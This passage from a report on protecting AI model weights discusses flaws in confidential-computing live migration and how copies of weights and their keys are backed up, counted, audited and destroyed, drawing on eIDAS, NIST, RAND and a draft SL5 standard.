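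Intel's live migration is more elaborate. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, explain that a helper virtual machine at each end checks the other platform against a policy. The two helpers then exchange 256-bit session keys, and the processors' TDX firmware encrypts the memory for transfer. Live migration and support for nested virtual machines together added 34,862 lines of code to that firmware.

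The review, a collaboration between Google and Intel, found five vulnerabilities. Four could leak the firmware's own confidential memory, and the worst let the host computer take full control of a protected virtual machine. SecurityWeek reports that the host could change the machine's settings during the import, after the firmware had checked them but before it used them. The host could thus make a migratable machine open to debugging and read all its decrypted data. The owner's attestation check would not have prevented this, because the host could wait until the machine had passed the check and received its secrets. The flaw violates the condition that a secret's attributes must stay unchanged when the secret moves.

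Swidowski and colleagues say that Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities in firmware versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the platform, and that Google found no evidence of attacks on its customers. Intel's account, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), adds that the review flagged another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. Microsoft had already found several vulnerabilities in the same generation of the firmware, in a review that Intel says covered 29 attack vectors. The later review did not cover the helper that decides whether a destination is acceptable, because Google did not consider the helper ready.

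Another AMD flaw became public in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how ETH Zurich researchers defeated SEV-SNP, a newer version of SEV, without touching the hardware. A cloud provider could use malicious startup firmware to leave the chip's memory routing unlocked and stop the processor from setting up its table of access rights. The researchers could then forge attestations or turn on debugging for a machine that had already passed attestation.

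Debugging features gave the host access to protected memory in all three cases, since Buhren and colleagues also built modified firmware that ignored a customer's ban on debugging. An owner of sealed weights therefore has good reason to ask for chips on which nobody can enable debugging after manufacture. The owner should also turn off live migration on any machine that holds a weight key. This would cause little more than a short interruption, because a replacement machine can start afresh and request the key through attestation.

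### When the new chip has a different maker

If the new accelerators come from another vendor, the owner has to accept signatures from a different root of trust, which is the key or hardware that all of a vendor's attestations depend on. This may happen often, because large AI companies increasingly use chips from several vendors. Jang notes that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs.

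These chips do not offer equal protection. In Jang's survey of public documentation, only NVIDIA's GPUs had confidential computing on the chip. AMD's accelerators relied on the host processor to extend its TEE to them, and Trainium and Inferentia had no comparable memory encryption. Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing at the time. NIST's guidance did not cover accelerators, so owners had no common official standard for comparing vendors' claims.

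Google has since closed part of this gap. In IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), AMD calls the TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Its host processors are AMD's fifth-generation EPYC chips. According to TechRadar, AMD's SEV checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory, but important security details remain unpublished.

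An owner moving weights from NVIDIA hardware to this system would therefore have to trust both Google and AMD. If the key service required valid evidence from both, a thief would find it harder to fake a machine. But a flaw in either vendor's components could expose the weights on a genuine machine. The ETH Zurich researchers confirmed their attack on the generation of EPYC processors that hosts the TPU 8tx, so a careful owner would release keys only to machines whose firmware includes AMD's fix.

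The root of trust can also change even if the vendor stays the same. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX from later server processors in favour of TDX, but will support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s. An owner that runs its key service in SGX will have to move it to another TEE before that support ends. Owners who use only TDX may also be affected, because an SGX enclave signs TDX's remote attestations, as Swidowski and colleagues explain. Intel will presumably need another way to sign them, and key services will have to be updated to verify the new signatures.

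### Running both generations at once

While the old cluster stays in service, the owner could give the new key to a few groups of chips, send them copies of real requests and compare their answers with the old cluster's. If the results were good, the owner could move customers over gradually and return to the old cluster if something failed.

Running both generations at once adds their risks together. Suppose the old hardware has a 1% chance of exposing the weights during the overlap, and the new hardware, which is less tested, has a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or almost 3%. These numbers are arbitrary, but both risks grow as the overlap gets longer. The DNS root key's managers avoided this combined risk because their old and new HSMs held different private keys, and they could revoke either.

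Separate keys for the old copy, the new copy and the master file limit the damage from a stolen key, as they do for backups. They would not reduce the harm if the old copy itself leaked, because that copy is a complete and more precise version of the model.

After the overlap, the owner also has to remove the old generation from the key service's policy. If the owner leaves the entry in place in case it needs the old cluster again, someone who extracts an attestation key from a discarded chip could use it to obtain any weight key that the policy releases to that generation, even after the owner has shut down its last old server.

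## What rules govern who may copy secrets, how many copies exist and when they are destroyed?

Rules for cryptographic keys limit who may copy them and how many copies may exist. Rules for model weights are newer and much less specific, so an owner who wants precise limits has to borrow them from the rules for keys.

### Backup copies of signing keys in EU law

Under eIDAS, the European Union's regulation on electronic signatures, people can leave their signing key with a provider, which keeps it in remote hardware and uses it at their request. Only a provider with the EU's "qualified" status may duplicate such a key, and only for backup and at the signatory's request. The duplicates must be as secure as the original, and the provider may keep no more of them than it needs to ensure continuity of the service. Better Regulation's *Annex II Requirements for qualified electronic signature creation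 devices* shows that the EU deleted these conditions from Annex II in May 2024. They are now in Article 29a.

The regulation appears to leave no way to back up a key on a person's own card. That is tolerable because someone who loses the card can get a new key and certificate.

Article 29a gives no maximum number of duplicates. The owner of sealed weights could calculate one from the risk of loss they would accept. If each storage site had a 5% chance of losing its copy in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing every copy would be 0.25% with two sites and 0.0125% with three. An owner who would accept a 0.1% risk needs three copies, and a rule like the EU's would not allow a fourth.

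The equal-security requirement is strict. LastPass's stolen backup would probably have failed it, because an employee could use a home computer to open the vault that held the decryption key.

Certification rules can also force a provider to move a key to new hardware while the old hardware still works. Under eIDAS, a signing device's certification lasts at most five years, with a vulnerability check every two years. The certifying body must cancel it if the provider leaves known flaws unfixed. From 19 August 2027, auditors will assess providers against a technical standard named in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1567* (2025), which also requires a vulnerability scan at least every quarter.

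### NIST's guidance on stored keys

Revision 5 of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* divides a key's life into four phases: before use, in use, after use and destroyed. A key must never return to an earlier phase. A key that encrypts model weights would enter the after-use phase when the owner retired the model but kept the file. Machines could still use the key to decrypt the old ciphertext, but not to encrypt anything new. Backups make it hard to keep keys from returning to an earlier phase, since restoring an old HSM backup can bring back a key that its owner has destroyed.

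NIST also allows an organisation to distribute a private signature key it has generated to its own employees and devices, but not to other organisations. This rule doesn't cover the keys that encrypt model weights, because those keys are symmetric. A similar rule for weight keys would let an owner distribute them to its own clusters but not to a partner's.

The draft of revision 6 of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) addresses backup and archiving separately for each type of key. NIST published the draft in December 2025 and, according to its *Key Management Guidelines*, took comments until 5 February 2026. A key may have to remain available for as long as it protects data, so owners commonly keep copies in separate places. NIST recommends checking the integrity of each copy periodically.

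Some keys need much stricter limits on backup. In stateful hash-based signatures, a method designed to resist quantum computers, each signature uses up a one-time key. A device restored from an old backup could use the same one-time key twice, which might let someone forge signatures.

The draft is looser than non-exportability requires in one respect. NIST wants any key that leaves an HSM to be encrypted, but its general rules for stored keys also accept physical protection alone, such as a safe. A weight key printed on paper and locked in a safe could satisfy the general rules, although anyone who opened the safe could read it. An owner of sealed weights would have to forbid this or put only one share of the key in each safe.

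### Do RAND's recommendations conflict?

In 2024, RAND advised AI companies to reduce the number of copies of their weights and centralise the rest. A later RAND table of controls for model weights includes MW.BR-1, which is to back up weights regularly and store the backups in secure locations. Taken literally, this control adds copies, which conflicts with the 2024 advice. The RAND list of deployment controls described earlier does not include backup.

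RAND's reasons for MW.BR-1 are mostly weak. The four threats it lists beside MW.BR-1 are all forms of model theft or supply chain attack, and none involves fire or hardware failure. RAND also claims that backups help prevent unauthorised access, theft and replication, which seems wrong because each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Its other reason, that backups allow recovery after a compromise, is much stronger.

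An owner can follow both recommendations by counting readable copies separately from encrypted ones. A thief could read the model on any machine that holds plaintext weights or can obtain the weight key, so the owner should have as few of these machines as possible. An extra copy of the ciphertext adds little risk as long as its key stays elsewhere. The owner can also centralise control without keeping everything in one building, for example by using one key service to control who can decrypt files stored in several cities.

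The meaning of "regularly" should also depend on whether the model is still being trained. A finished model's weights never change, so one good set of backups is enough, though it should be checked regularly. A model in training needs new backups as its weights change. Weekly backups to three sites would produce 156 encrypted files in a year. If each site kept only its latest four files and one from each quarter, in case an error had gone unnoticed, there would be at most 24. If each week's backup had its own key, the owner could make the rest unreadable by deleting their keys.

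### Two people for each operation

The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires two authorised people to approve sensitive commands, especially those involving protected models or their keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian at SenL-5, the highest of five levels of staff vetting. Custodians go through interviews and reference checks, repeat their screening every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company also monitors their work closely.

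Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company's staff vetting offers limited protection against a capable state, which makes the second person especially important. They want technology to enforce the two-person rule, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. In commentary on the rule that they reproduce, NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

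Copying after a chip failure has to be automatic, so it can't wait for two people to approve each copy. The draft lets each organisation decide which commands need dual authorisation, so an owner could require it for adding machines to the approved set instead. Changing the key service's policy, releasing a backup key and deleting keys should also need two people. Without that rule for deletion, one person with access to every copy of the weight key could destroy the model by deleting them all.

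Some deletions cannot wait for approval. Thiergart and colleagues mention erasing sensitive data as a possible response to tampering. An intruder might trigger this erasure to disable a site, so the owner needs a copy of the key elsewhere.

### Destroying weights by deleting a key

An owner might want to destroy weights when it abandons a model, leaves a rented data centre or no longer needs an old backup. Overwriting every encrypted file is slow, and some files may be on drives that nobody can reach. Deleting the key is quick and makes all the files encrypted under it unreadable. NIST suggests this method, called cryptographic sanitisation, for large volumes of encrypted key material, and it suits weights because they are also large.

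The method fails if any copy of the key survives. Suppose two HSMs hold a weight key *K*, and a forgotten server holds *E* = Wrap(*M*, *K*), a copy wrapped under *M*:

1. The owner deletes *K* from both HSMs.
2. Someone finds *E* on the old server.
3. An HSM that still holds *M* unwraps *E* and recovers *K*.
4. *K* decrypts any surviving copy of the ciphertext.

Deleting *M* as well would prevent this, provided that no backup of *M* survived, but it would also destroy every other key that exists only under *M*. An owner who wants to destroy models one at a time therefore needs a separate wrapping key for each. A key can also be recovered from custodians' shares, so in a 3-of-5 scheme it remains recoverable until at least three shares are gone.

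Each additional copy of a key raises the chance that one survives deletion. If ten copies exist, and each deletion has an independent 2% chance of failing unnoticed, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%.

A second layer of encryption would make deletion more reliable. NIST describes double key encryption, in which a cloud provider encrypts a customer's already encrypted key material again, so that reading it takes both keys. Weights protected this way would become unreadable once either key was gone. If each key had an 18% chance of surviving deletion, the chance that both survived would be about 3%. But accidental loss would also become more likely. If the owner had a 5% chance of losing each key by mistake, the chance of losing the model would be 9.75%.

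Deleting an encryption key does not erase unencrypted copies of the weights. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a system does not clear an accelerator's memory properly after a job, the next tenant may be able to read what is left. Unencrypted training files and versions of the model encrypted under other keys could also survive. For example, deleting the key to a 4-bit version leaves the 8-bit master intact. Deleting the key also does not stop a thief who has already copied both it and the ciphertext.

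The owner should therefore shut down the machines, clear their memory, delete every key, and erase whatever ciphertext it can reach in case a forgotten key turns up later. A device could sign a statement that it had erased its own key, but the statement would not cover copies the device had no record of.

### An inventory of copies

An organisation can only check or destroy the copies it knows about. NIST requires organisations to keep an inventory of long-term keys, and RAND recommends a central inventory of production models. Even together, these inventories could miss copies, because a list of models might have one entry for a model stored in 20 places and could leave out experimental and retired models.

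A more useful inventory would list every copy of the weights and of anything that can decrypt them. For the trillion-parameter example, it might include these entries:

| Item | Location | What someone needs to read the weights | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted 8-bit master | Three storage sites | The backup key | Compare all three copies with the signed hashes |
| Backup key | HSMs at two other sites | Approval from two people, and the encrypted master | Decrypt a test block |
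| Shares of the backup key | Five custodians | Any three shares, and the encrypted master | Confirm that all five still exist |
| Encrypted 4-bit version | Current cluster | The everyday weight key | Delete when the model retires |
| Plaintext 4-bit weights | Accelerator memory | Access to the hardware | Clear before any repair or sale |
| Encrypted test version from last year | A drive in a cupboard | An unidentified key | Find the key and destroy both |

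NIST explains that organisations often store a key's identifier alongside the data the key protects. Staff can then see which key opens which file, and the inventory doesn't need to contain any keys. A thief could still use the inventory to learn where to look, so the owner has to protect it.

The inventory should also list the storage medium. NIST puts the physical life of flash drives at 10 to 100 years, but warns that they can lose data if left unpowered for a long time. A custodian who left a share for a retired model on such a drive might find the share unreadable.

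The owner can check the inventory against the key service's records. If the service has released a key to 25 machines and the inventory lists 24, someone has to account for the extra machine. Guo and Tomlinson likewise recommend using model access history to detect anomalies.

### Rehearsing a restore

Backups can fail in ways that an inventory doesn't reveal, such as a missing password or a custodian who has moved abroad. A full rehearsal would find these problems, but it would also create readable weights at another site. The owner can avoid most of that risk by practising with a harmless file of the same size:

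1. Staff encrypt the dummy file under a test key and store both exactly as they store the real backup.
2. On a day that staff do not know in advance, the organiser declares one site and its HSM unavailable.
3. Staff fetch the file and check its hashes. Two people approve the release of the test key under the normal rules.
4. A machine at the backup site passes attestation, receives the test key and decrypts the file.
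5. Staff record how long each step took, delete the test key and correct any errors in the inventory.

The organiser could sometimes declare every HSM unavailable, which would force the custodians to use their shares.

The real backup still needs the hash comparison and the one-block decryption described earlier. The decryption performs the key's intended operation, which NIST accepts as one way to verify a stored key.

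These checks can't show that the restored weights would still work as a model. The owner could test that when it opens a new cluster by loading the weights from the backup instead of the old cluster. The new cluster needs a readable copy anyway, so the test would not create an extra one.

### When an emergency bypasses the rules

After a disaster, staff will be under pressure to restore the model quickly, and the usual approvers may be hard to reach. In its commentary in the SL5 draft, NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation when they have to respond immediately to protect the public or the environment. The loss of a commercial model will seldom be that urgent, but an owner might still set up an emergency account that lets one person release the backup key.

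An attacker could exploit such an account by causing the emergency. Cutting a site's power and phone lines might make staff switch to the weaker procedure, and the attacker would then need to deceive or bribe only one person.

The time saved is probably not worth this risk. At the price assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle costs $4.8 million a day. If a theft did $290 million of damage, the estimated cost of training the model, a shortcut that saved one day would be worth taking only if it raised the chance of theft by less than 1.7 percentage points. Counting the harm a thief could do to other people would lower that threshold.

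A better emergency procedure would still require two approvers but make them easier to reach. The owner could appoint deputies in several cities, much as the managers of the DNS root key appoint more officers than they need. The procedure could limit emergency releases to machines already in the approved set and immediately alert every custodian. If the rehearsals include this procedure, staff will be less tempted to improvise.

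### What the guidance for weights leaves out

None of the guidance for weights described here sets a maximum number of copies, requires a test restore or explains how to destroy a model. Thiergart and colleagues describe their draft as a partial set of additions to NIST's general security controls, limited to measures that take years to prepare. The draft doesn't yet cover contingency planning or the protection of storage media, where rules on backup and disposal would normally appear. The group plans to build the complete standard on existing US government requirements, which may fill some of these gaps.

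General backup rules would probably leave some questions about weights unanswered, such as whether a 4-bit version counts as another copy of the 8-bit model, whether a discarded accelerator counts as a storage device, and who may restore or destroy the weights if their owner goes bankrupt.

Guo and Tomlinson concluded in July 2026 that AI data centre security lacked established standards and best practices. Their draft, open for comment until 25 September, is a preliminary step towards such guidelines. It calls for final human approval of critical actions, but the example it gives is putting a model into production, not copying or deleting one.
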